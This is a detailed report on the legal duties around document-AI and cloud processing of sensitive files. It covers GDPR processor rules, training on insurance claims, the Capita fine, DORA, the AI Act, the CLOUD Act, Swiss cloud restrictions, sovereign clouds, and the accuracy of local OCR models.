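The Danish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how much a controller must know about the companies its processor hires. The board answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, adopted on 7 October 2024. A controller should always have to hand the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, and a description of what each one does, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's commentary, *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain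 do controller duties extend*. The insurer therefore has to know about the hosting company, the language-model company and anyone either of them hires to handle the claims.

BDK Advokati's *EDPB Opinion 22/2024* explains that processors should supply these names without being asked. The insurer also needs them to answer Anna, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service that people can generally ask for the actual recipients of their data, not just the categories.

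ClaimRead may recommend a sub-processor, but the insurer makes the final decision (Mondaq's *Latest EDPB opinion*). The EDPB does not expect the insurer to read every contract in the processing chain. According to Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation of key GDPR concepts*, a controller should judge case by case whether it needs to see a contract to demonstrate compliance. For Anna's claim, the insurer has good reason to read the contract with the language-model company, because that company receives medical text and may log it. The insurer has much less reason to read the contract with a company that only sends ClaimRead's invoices.

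### When the provider trains on the claims

Suppose ClaimRead wants to train a better model on the claims and sell it to other insurers. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. ClaimRead would then need its own legal basis and would have to inform the claimants.

A provider would probably rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) divides the test into three steps. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's interest.

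Improving a product could pass the first step. The second is harder to pass, because invented claims might be used instead of real ones, as synthetic cheques were for John Hancock's model. The third depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, which the board links to their relationship with the company and the context in which they gave the data. Anna sent her hospital report to an insurer to get a claim paid, and may never have heard of ClaimRead.

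Health data are subject to even stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits their use unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. Explicit consent is an exception, but ClaimRead has no contact with Anna and so cannot ask her for it. ClaimRead would also struggle to argue that the prohibition does not apply because most of the pages are not medical. The board cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on Meta, which held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and other items together and cannot separate them when it collects them. A batch of scanned claims fits this description well, since even a physiotherapist's bill reveals an injury.

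The insurer also needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception if it lets ClaimRead train on the claims, because it is then disclosing them to another controller for a new purpose. The French regulator, the CNIL, advised in 2022 that a customer must check whether each proposed reuse is compatible with the original purpose and authorise it in writing, rather than give blanket permission.

Amazon's terms treat service improvement as something the customer has instructed, but this wording doesn't determine Amazon's role, which depends on who actually decides the purpose of the processing. Fixing a fault that makes the service misread the insurer's own forms plausibly serves the insurer, but training a general model mainly serves Amazon, and a regulator could well treat Amazon as a controller for that training. An insurer can avoid this dispute by opting out of having its data used for service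 improvement.

### Whether the trained model counts as personal data

In 2024, regulators disagreed about whether a model that has memorised details from its training files contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July that large language models do not store personal data, because their parameters describe relations between fragments of words and contain no records of people. In December, the European Data Protection Board rejected this as a general rule, writing that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must judge each model separately.

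For a model to count as anonymous, there must be only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain such data through queries. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model designed to return details about people in its training data never counts as anonymous.

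The developer has to document its case, for example by showing how it limited personal data in the training set and how the model withstood attacks. Extraction experiments on document models are evidence of this kind. A developer would have trouble making its case for a model that supplies a person's name from a page on which the name is covered. Extracting the name this way requires the rest of the page, which an insurer's own staff have, though a developer could argue that few real attackers do.

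If ClaimRead's model fails the test, erasing the files is not enough to meet Article 28's requirement to delete the data at the end of the contract. Another insurer that buys the model also has to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. How thorough this check must be depends on the risk of the insurer's own use of the model.

The board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of the model if it is truly anonymous, even if the training was unlawful. The new claims that the second insurer feeds into it remain personal data. The board's position on unlawful training is open to criticism, since a company could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep selling it. However, a regulator can still punish the original training, and a model that reveals nothing about the people in the files poses little risk to them.

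### A code instead of a name

The insurer could replace Anna's name with a code before her text goes to the language-model company. Under a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice, the text might then not be personal data for that company, but it would still be personal data for the insurer.

The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the writers. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who found that the agency had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court partly sided with the agency in 2023. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU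 set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower court (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The court ruled that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the regulator did not have to analyse the content of each comment. It also ruled that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because the code may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the person. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at the time, so whether Deloitte could identify them was irrelevant.

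The Court applied the regulation that covers the EU's own institutions. That regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words as the GDPR, so the ruling also matters for companies (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*). British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

The ruling does not help ClaimRead, because it receives scans with Anna's name and signature. The language-model company might benefit if it gets only coded text and has no access to the key. Even then, a rare injury, a hospital and the date of a crash may be enough to identify her through a local news report. Either way, the insurer must name or describe the recipients in its privacy notice. The ruling did not decide whether the insurer still needs an Article 28 contract with a recipient that cannot identify anyone, so a cautious insurer will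 sign one.

### What Capita was fined for

In October 2025 the British regulator, the ICO, fined two companies in the Capita outsourcing group a total of £14 million over a cyberattack in March 2023. Capita runs pension schemes and manages documents for other organisations. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the attackers took data on 6,656,037 people, including scans of passports, driving licences and bank cards, copies of signatures, and health information.

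| | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the fine | Controller | Processor |
| People affected in that role | 213,887 | 5,741,544 |
| Articles broken | 5(1)(f) and 32 | 32 |
| Fine proposed in April 2025 | £25 million | £20 million |
| Final fine | £8 million | £6 million |

Other companies in the group held the remaining records. Capita Pension Solutions worked for more than 600 organisations that provide pensions, and the breach affected 325 of them.

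The attack started at 7:52 a.m. on 22 March, when an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's software raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later. The company aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The intruder had obtained a powerful administrator account by 12:21 p.m. on the first day, so a timely response might have stopped the attack. A week later, the intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data and then locked Capita's staff out of their systems.

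The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists the company's security failures. Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into levels, so the intruder could move between parts of the network. People had flagged this weakness at least three times. The team monitoring alerts was understaffed and had missed its targets for months. Capita commissioned simulated attacks on systems holding millions of records only when it installed them, and business units did not share the findings.

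The notice shows that a processor cannot leave security to its clients. The ICO fined the pensions company under Article 32 even though the pension providers were the controllers. The parent paid more, although its case involved fewer people. This may be because it also broke a basic principle of the law, which doubles the maximum fine, and because it was responsible for most of the group's computer systems.

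The size of the fine is harder to defend as a deterrent. The ICO's starting point was £58 million, according to HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*. It reduced the amount after Capita described its improvements and its support for the people affected, admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. The final £14 million is less than 0.6 per cent of the group's annual revenue of about £2.4 billion. The pensions company's share comes to about £1.05 per person.

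Capita also undercounted the people affected at first. In January 2024 it reported that 2.9 million were affected through its work as a processor, but in September it corrected this to 6.0 million because the first count had left out pension services.

### Extra rules for banks and insurers

The GDPR protects people's data, while the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, aims to keep banks and insurers running when technology fails. DORA also gives these firms stronger rights against document services.

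Under DORA, the insurer's contract with ClaimRead must name the countries or regions where ClaimRead provides the service and stores the data, and ClaimRead must announce any change in advance. The insurer must be able to get its data back if ClaimRead goes bankrupt. ClaimRead must help with an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand.

Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the insurer's finances or its service to customers. The insurer and its supervisor then get full rights to inspect ClaimRead and copy documents, and the contract must include an exit plan with a transition period. Paying claims is central to an insurer's business, so a service that reads every claim would probably count as supporting such a function, whereas a tool that only sorts old files might not.

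The insurer must also keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, including the subcontractors that support critical functions. This register overlaps with the list of sub-processors that the EDPB expects, so it makes sense to keep the two together.

Supervisors use these registers to find the suppliers that the whole sector depends on. In November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities for finance published their first list of critical providers. The 19 companies on it include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lead supervisor can inspect these companies and issue recommendations. It can impose daily penalties on a provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but it cannot directly force one to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks and insurers to stop using the service.

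DORA does not apply to public bodies such as benefits offices, nor does it apply in Britain. The British Treasury can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector for similar oversight.

### When the AI Act treats a document tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, or that public authorities use to decide who gets or loses essential benefits. It does not generally cover insurance claims, so ClaimRead's service would not be high-risk just because it reads medical reports.

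A system on the list can be exempt from the strict rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The act's preamble gives examples that closely match document AI: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and indexing or searching files. However, a listed system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour.

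| Tool | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Copies the income from a payslip into a loan form | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Scores a borrower's reliability from bank statements | High-risk |
| Sorts letters to a benefits office by subject | Exempt, or not on the list |
| Recommends whether a medical report justifies a benefit | High-risk |
| Summarises an applicant's medical history for a life insurer | Uncertain; high-risk if it evaluates the applicant's health |
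| Reads a repair bill for a car insurance claim | Not on the list |

Summarising tools are the difficult case, and language models make them common. A summary that mentions a past depression but omits a full recovery can influence the price of a policy as much as a score can. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system.

High-risk status brings duties on risk management, the quality of training data and human oversight. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system. The act requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A document tool may therefore retain details from a file for longer, so developers should keep page contents out of the logs.

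These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content for the listed uses. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and took effect on 2 August 2026. It matters for an insurer's chatbot but not for software that reads a form. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the act will take full effect in 2028.

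### The changes still under negotiation

The postponement was one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers this half largely cosmetic because it delayed but did not remove what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

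The other half would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation just because someone else could identify the person. The member states rejected this when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the narrower definition.

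The member states did accept changes that would help developers train AI. Their text clarifies the legal ground for using personal data in training and would allow some use of sensitive data under new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, summarises the result as more AI training and less data protection. Even with a clearer legal ground, ClaimRead, as a processor, would still have to become a controller before it could train for its own purposes. But the change on sensitive data could weaken the strongest barrier to training on medical claims, depending on the final safeguards.

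The European Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. Its talks have stalled because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article that the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv published on 7 December 2026. Insurers that sign a contract now therefore have to follow the existing GDPR.

### Can customers negotiate with or audit a cloud giant?

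Article 28 describes a customer that gives instructions, approves each sub-processor and inspects the premises. Critics object that this differs greatly from how organisations buy cloud services. A small insurer accepts standard terms on a website, and the provider can change them several times in a summer, as Amazon did in 2026. If the insurer objects to a new sub-processor, its only practical remedy is often to stop using the service. No provider could let hundreds of thousands of customers inspect its data centres, and such visits would put other customers' data at risk.

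Regulators formally hold that weak bargaining power does not excuse a controller that accepts unlawful terms. This is legally correct, since otherwise the largest providers would face the fewest limits, but in practice a small insurer must either accept a risk it cannot assess or go without the service. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on processors adds to the paperwork, and even a complete list of sub-processors' names and addresses does not show whether one of them has left a server unsecured.

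Large customers and customers that act together have achieved more. After a privacy assessment, the Dutch government persuaded Microsoft to change its terms in 2019, and Microsoft then extended similar terms to commercial customers worldwide. Banks and insurers jointly audit major cloud providers through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. DORA allows such joint audits and gives supervisors powers that no single customer has. Under its detailed rules, a bank or insurer may use a provider's certificates, but for a critical function it should not rely on them alone over the long term.

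An audit also finds problems only in the areas it covers. At Capita, the serious weakness was in accounts shared across the group, so an inspection of the pensions business alone might have missed it. But Capita already knew about the weakness, so a pension provider that had used its right to information to request a list of unresolved security findings, with dates, might have learned of it without an on-site inspection.

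Without negotiating, a small insurer can opt out of training, choose a mode in which the provider does not write pages to disk, and remove pages the service does not need. The criticism remains strongest for local councils and benefits offices, which hold some of the most sensitive files. DORA does not give them audit rights or a supervisor that can inspect the provider for them, so they have to buy jointly to get comparable terms.

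## Public records on American-owned clouds

The European Commission leads the EU institutions' purchasing of Microsoft products, so it has far more bargaining power than a local council. Even so, the institutions' privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), found in March 2024 that the Commission had broken the law in its use of Microsoft 365. The EDPS closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft changed the contract and parts of the service. American courts can still order American companies to hand over files stored in Europe.

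### The Commission's contract with Microsoft

The EDPS opened the investigation on 12 May 2021, five days after the Commission signed a new licence agreement. An earlier investigation had produced recommendations in March 2020, but the Commission appeared not to have dealt with several of the main concerns. The table compares the findings in the EDPS decision (2024) with the changes that Wiewiórowski, as head of the office, accepted in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (2025).

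| Subject | Finding in March 2024 | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The agreement did not specify which types of data Microsoft could collect for which purposes | The Commission has specified both |
| Instructions | Too unclear to limit Microsoft to what the Commission wanted | Binding instructions cover Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors |
| Transfers abroad | The Commission had not worked out which data went to which recipients in which countries | The contract limits transfers to listed countries, and the Commission has specified the recipients |
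| Demands from governments | The Commission had not assessed the laws of all the countries involved | New terms cover disclosure and notice of such demands |

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to correct these failings. From that date, the Commission also had to stop all data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision. An adequacy decision is a formal finding that a country protects personal data to essentially the same standard as the EU.

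Microsoft objected that findings based on the situation in May 2021 would harm its reputation by suggesting a current breach. The EDPS answered that the law allows reprimands for past breaches, and found that most of the breaches in this case had continued until the day of its decision. The Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

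Microsoft also finished its EU Data Boundary, a programme to keep customers' data within the EU and four neighbouring countries, including Switzerland and Norway. Some data still leave under exceptions. Wiewiórowski accepted occasional transfers to listed countries that lack an adequacy decision, on the ground that they served important reasons of public interest.

His conclusion on government access is harder to accept. He wrote that the Commission had ensured that Microsoft would disclose data processed in Europe only when EU or national law required it. But a contractual promise from Microsoft does not bind an American judge. A month earlier, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without French approval, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft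 gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* (2025).

The case concerned an office suite, but public bodies keep many of the same papers in office suites as in document systems. Letters arrive as email attachments, staff save scans in shared folders, and an assistant such as Copilot can summarise both. A council that sends scans to Azure Document Intelligence also needs the answers that the Commission lacked in 2021: which data Microsoft receives, why, and which other companies can get them.

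### Storage, staff and courts

A promise that data "stay in Europe" usually covers only where the provider stores the files, and may not cover who can operate the system. If an engineer at an American company can log in to a server in Frankfurt and open a claimant's letter, EU regulators treat that access as a transfer to the United States, even though the file stays in Frankfurt.

A court may be able to order disclosure of a file stored in another country, because it can put pressure on a company that has offices, staff or money within its reach, and the company may be able to retrieve the file from anywhere. A benefits office could therefore store its letters in Frankfurt, allow only European staff to maintain the server, and still use a provider that has to obey an American court.

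### How an American warrant reaches a file in Frankfurt

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, settled a dispute between Microsoft and the American government over a drug-investigation warrant for data that Microsoft stored in Ireland. An appeal court ruled in 2016 that the company did not have to produce the data, and Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

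The law applies to companies that offer the public communication services or computer storage and processing. A cloud service that reads scans seems to fit the second description. Suppose that a benefits office in Lyon keeps scanned letters with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, and an American prosecutor believes that one folder contains evidence of identity fraud. A request for the folder would normally go as follows:

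1. The prosecutor applies to a court with authority over the cloud company, which is easy to find if the company is American.
2. The prosecutor gives a sworn statement. The judge must find probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the folder contains evidence of it. The warrant must describe the data, so the prosecutor cannot demand the whole archive in the hope of finding something.
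3. The cloud company receives the warrant and checks whether it controls the folder. It can ask the prosecutor to approach the benefits office instead, and can warn the office unless a secrecy order forbids this.
4. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant.
5. If the court refuses, the company has to hand over the letters.

The fourth step protects European customers less than it seems to. U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* gives a provider 14 days to object that a warrant conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data access agreement with the United States. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists agreements with Britain and Australia, and negotiations with Canada and the EU. For a customer in France or Switzerland, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges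 consider another country's interests. The CLOUD Act leaves that doctrine in place but does not guarantee that the objection will succeed.

*Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a briefing by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, describes the act as a tool for investigating serious crimes such as terrorism. That is its stated purpose, but the legal limit to serious crime applies to requests under the agreements with other governments, not to ordinary American warrants. If investigators notify the customer, the statute also lets them obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order, which require less evidence than a warrant. Microsoft says it requires a warrant for content.

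A short retention period limits what investigators can obtain with a warrant, because a provider cannot hand over a page it has deleted. However, investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order. Deletion after 24 hours therefore helps only if it happens before the preservation request arrives.

### How often it happens

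Microsoft publishes figures on demands for the data of its enterprise customers, which are mainly organisations with more than 50 user licences:

| Period | Law enforcement requests about enterprise customers, worldwide | Non-American customers whose content, stored abroad, went to American law enforcement | Customers among these in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 173 | 5 | None in the EU or EFTA |
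| January to June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 in the EU |
| July to December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 in the EU or EFTA |

Microsoft says the EU customer in early 2025 was a contractor for the American government. Bär & Karrer knew of no case involving a public body as of April 2026. They also report that Amazon says it has never disclosed the data of a company or government agency outside the United States under such an order.

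These numbers suggest that the risk to an ordinary benefits office is low. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* states that such disclosures equal 0.008 per cent of all the demands the company receives, which makes the risk look even lower, but most of those demands concern personal accounts such as Hotmail. The 13 cases in the table equal about 2.4 per cent of the requests about enterprise customers. Neither percentage is the chance that a particular council's files will be disclosed, because that chance would depend on how many enterprise customers Microsoft has.

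The table also leaves out intelligence agencies. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a special court approves a surveillance programme each year. The government can then order companies to disclose the communications of particular foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received fewer than 500 FISA orders for content, which affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. Microsoft does not report how many of these accounts belonged to organisations, and American law bars the company from ever telling a customer about a FISA order.

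### The framework for routine transfers

Most data cross the Atlantic without any court order, for example when a company in the United States processes a page or helps a European customer with a fault. Many organisations rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework for these transfers. Since July 2023, it has let them send personal data to participating American companies without adding separate safeguards. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

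The EU's Court of Justice annulled two earlier arrangements because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, tried to have the current one annulled. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, an American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, was not independent, and that intelligence agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval.

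The EU's General Court rejected Philippe Latombe's case on 3 September 2025. It found that the United States provided adequate protection when the Commission adopted the framework, and noted that the review court could examine surveillance afterwards (King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025)). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025)) and was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026.

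The General Court assessed the position in 2023, so its judgment does not cover later changes. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the FTC without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. noyb is the privacy group of Max Schrems, whose cases brought down the two earlier arrangements.

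The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Duball reports that officials from both sides defended the framework at a conference in November. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned its commercial side, not government access, and did not affect other legal tools for transfers.

noyb goes too far when it writes that the framework has collapsed, because it remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it. But a public body should not sign a long contract that depends on it. If the framework fell, the body could still use the EU's model contract clauses, but it would have to know which data went where and assess the risks. The Commission had signed such clauses with Microsoft without doing either.

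### The Swiss commissioners' resolution

The conference of Switzerland's data protection commissioners, privatim, takes a stricter view than the EDPS. Its *Resolution zur Auslagerung von Datenbearbeitungen in die Cloud* (2025) concludes that in most cases public bodies may not put sensitive personal data or data under a legal duty of secrecy into software run by large international providers. It names Microsoft 365 as an example. The canton of Glarus opted out of the resolution.

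The commissioners object that the provider can usually read the data, and that a Swiss authority cannot check the provider's security or its long chain of staff and subcontractors. Providers can also change their terms unilaterally. The commissioners consider it unclear how far the law lets authorities place official secrets in any cloud, and they cite the CLOUD Act, which also covers American companies' data centres in Switzerland. They allow an exception only if the authority encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. A legal opinion on the canton of Bern's website, *Verfassungs- und völkerrechtliche Vorgaben der Bekanntgabe von Personendaten ins Ausland*, sets the same condition for American clouds.

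Lawyers have criticised the resolution. datenrecht.ch's *privatim Resolution zur Auslagerung von Datenbearbeitungen in die Cloud* (2025) argues that the resolution amounts to a ban on cloud software for such data, which only the legislature should impose. The commentary also raises the question of whether the realistic alternatives are any safer. Bär & Karrer want a separate risk analysis for each project. They warn that European providers often have less mature AI functions and fewer security certificates, so a small authority has to do more of the checking itself.

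The critics' best argument is that the alternatives can be less private. Capita lost data on 6.7 million people with no foreign court involved, and a canton that moves its files to a poorly protected local server makes them less private. The commissioners also go too far when they write that an authority cannot influence the likelihood of a violation, since it can choose a service that deletes each page after reading it.

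The critics are less convincing about which files would interest American authorities. datenrecht.ch suggests that intelligence agencies care more about payment data than health data, but tax and benefits offices collect bank statements, which contain payment data. Bär & Karrer consider ordinary administrative files unlikely targets, yet list identity data among the things that criminal investigators typically seek. Document AI routinely processes identity data in scanned passports and proofs of address.

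Some buyers already apply limits similar to those in the resolution, although it is not a law. Bär & Karrer report that in a February 2026 tender for a health data system, the Swiss health office required that no part of the infrastructure depend technically or legally on a foreign jurisdiction.

### Why a document model needs the key

The commissioners' exception works well for storage. If a canton encrypts a scanned medical report on its own computer before uploading it, an American warrant would produce only encrypted data that the provider could not decrypt.

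A document model cannot use that encrypted file either. OCR finds letters by detecting strokes and edges in the image, and good encryption leaves no visible trace of them. A cloud provider therefore has to process a readable page, as Google does with the claims that viesure sends it.

Some providers let customers keep the encryption key on their own equipment, so the cloud service must send that equipment a request to unlock each file. The canton can log these requests, refuse them, or cut off access to all its stored files at once. But each approval lets the provider's computer decrypt the file, and the transcript and extracted fields also stay readable until the software encrypts them.

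A customer-held key therefore protects archived pages much better than pages being analyzed. heise online's *Switzerland* concludes that the resolution would leave authorities using Microsoft 365 mostly as online storage for sensitive data. To use document AI on such data, the canton would have to run the model itself, remove the sensitive details first, or use protected hardware that prevents the provider from seeing the decrypted pages.

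### What "sovereign" clouds change

American providers have responded to these concerns with "sovereign" clouds. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that staff living in Europe would control remote access to its sovereign cloud systems. In January 2026 Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. It is separate from Amazon's other cloud regions, and German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU.

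In another arrangement, European companies run American cloud software. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's.

| Arrangement | Where files are stored | Who can operate the system | Whose courts can order disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider's ordinary European region | Mainly Europe, with exceptions that vary by service | The provider's staff, possibly outside Europe | European and American |
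| American-owned sovereign cloud | Europe | Mainly staff who live in Europe | European, and probably American |
| European company running American software | Europe | The European company, which depends on the American supplier for updates | European; American only if the operator has strong enough ties to the United States or the supplier controls the data |
| European provider with its own software | Usually Europe | The provider and its subcontractors | European, and courts in other countries where it does business |

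The American-owned services improve storage and staffing. A support engineer on another continent can no longer open a file as part of ordinary work, which also reduces routine transfers. But it is unclear whether these services keep the files from American courts. According to Bär & Karrer, the CLOUD Act covers files that a company controls in law or in practice. An American parent company might therefore have to order its German subsidiary to produce a file. The subsidiary could refuse because European law forbids the disclosure, but it is uncertain how an American judge would respond.

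A European operator has a stronger defence, since the American supplier neither owns it nor holds its files. The operator still has to check the supplier's updates, because they could send data out of the system or give outsiders access to it.

Some foreign courts can still order European-owned cloud companies to hand over data. In September 2025, an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data stored in Europe. According to Bär & Karrer, the court relied on the company's "virtual presence" in Canada through a subsidiary. European authorities can also demand files, and since August 2026 an EU regulation has let investigators in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another.

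A public body that wants document AI must also check that the model runs inside the sovereign cloud. If it stores letters there but sends each page to a language model in the provider's ordinary cloud, the page is exposed to that cloud's staff and subject to its retention rules and to the courts with jurisdiction over it.

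## Local models, redaction and protected hardware

A sovereign cloud changes who runs the computer, but that computer still has to read the pages. An organisation can expose less data by running the model on its own machines, by removing identifying details before it uploads anything, or by renting a computer whose processor keeps the pages encrypted in memory.

### A toolkit that runs locally by default

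In *OnPrem.LLM*, Maiya (2025) describes free software for using language models on private documents. Maiya works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research institute. By default, the software runs entirely on the user's own machine, which can be an ordinary computer or a server with graphics processors.

Suppose a benefits office gives the toolkit a folder of scanned letters. The software runs OCR on the images, extracts any tables and saves the text in a searchable store on the same machine. A downloaded language model can then extract fields, sort the letters by type or summarise them. When a caseworker asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model, which answers from them. Staff can do all this through a web page, without programming. Maiya lists public-sector uses such as reading CVs and analysing survey answers.

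Maiya later added an option to send text from the toolkit to cloud models, and a developer can switch between local and cloud models with little change to the program. Someone who switches to a cloud model for a public report and forgets to switch back would send the next claimant's letter to the provider. A firewall that blocks the machine's outgoing connections protects the letters better than the default setting. The text store also needs a deletion date, because it is the same kind of searchable copy that OpticsML left open.

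### How accurate downloadable models are

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested cloud services and downloadable models on 4,317 pages, including government forms from 30 countries, financial statements and insurance filings. Its scoring is designed to deduct at least ten points out of 100 for a single serious error, such as a wrong value on a form. The third column below averages the five subjects other than charts.

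| System | Overall | Without charts | Forms | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse Agentic Plus (cloud) | 90.1 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (cloud) | 85.7 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 74.1 |
| Infinity-Parser2 Pro (downloadable) | 77.1 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 55.6 |
| LightOnOCR-3 0.8B (downloadable) | 75.9 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 61.2 |
| Azure Document Intelligence (cloud) | 66.1 | 79.1 | 76.3 | 1.5 |

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, so LlamaParse's first place should be treated with some caution. Azure's low total comes mainly from charts, which its default configuration does not convert into data, but few letters to a benefits office contain charts. On forms, Azure was about two points ahead of both downloadable models. An office could therefore replace Azure with a small local model and lose little accuracy, but it would lose more by choosing that model over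 the best cloud systems.

In an earlier edition of the test, reported in *ParseBench* (2026), Amazon Textract scored 47.9 and Google Document AI 50.4, while Qwen 3 VL, a downloadable model with eight billion parameters, scored 62.0. Textract still scored ten points higher than Qwen on tables.

*Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compares cloud and local systems on 315 pages, over half of them Arabic. The cloud services Azure and Google had lower overall error rates than every local system. Wrong, missing and added characters amounted to 14.5 per cent of the text for Azure, 15.2 for Google and 19.9 for Surya, the best local system. On printed English, the local model olmOCR 2 had the lowest rate, 1.3 per cent against Google's 3.5. But it returned less than half the text on 31 per cent of pages with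 tables, while Azure and Google did this on none. The reference transcripts came from another AI model, so these rates measure agreement with that model and not strict accuracy.

Some small models score almost perfectly on OmniDocBench, a widely used test of 1,651 pages. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports 96.96 out of 100, and *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.58 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Scores on clean pages overstate how well a system will read phone photographs. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), OvisOCR2 scored 93.9 on clean pages and 85.6 in real-world conditions.

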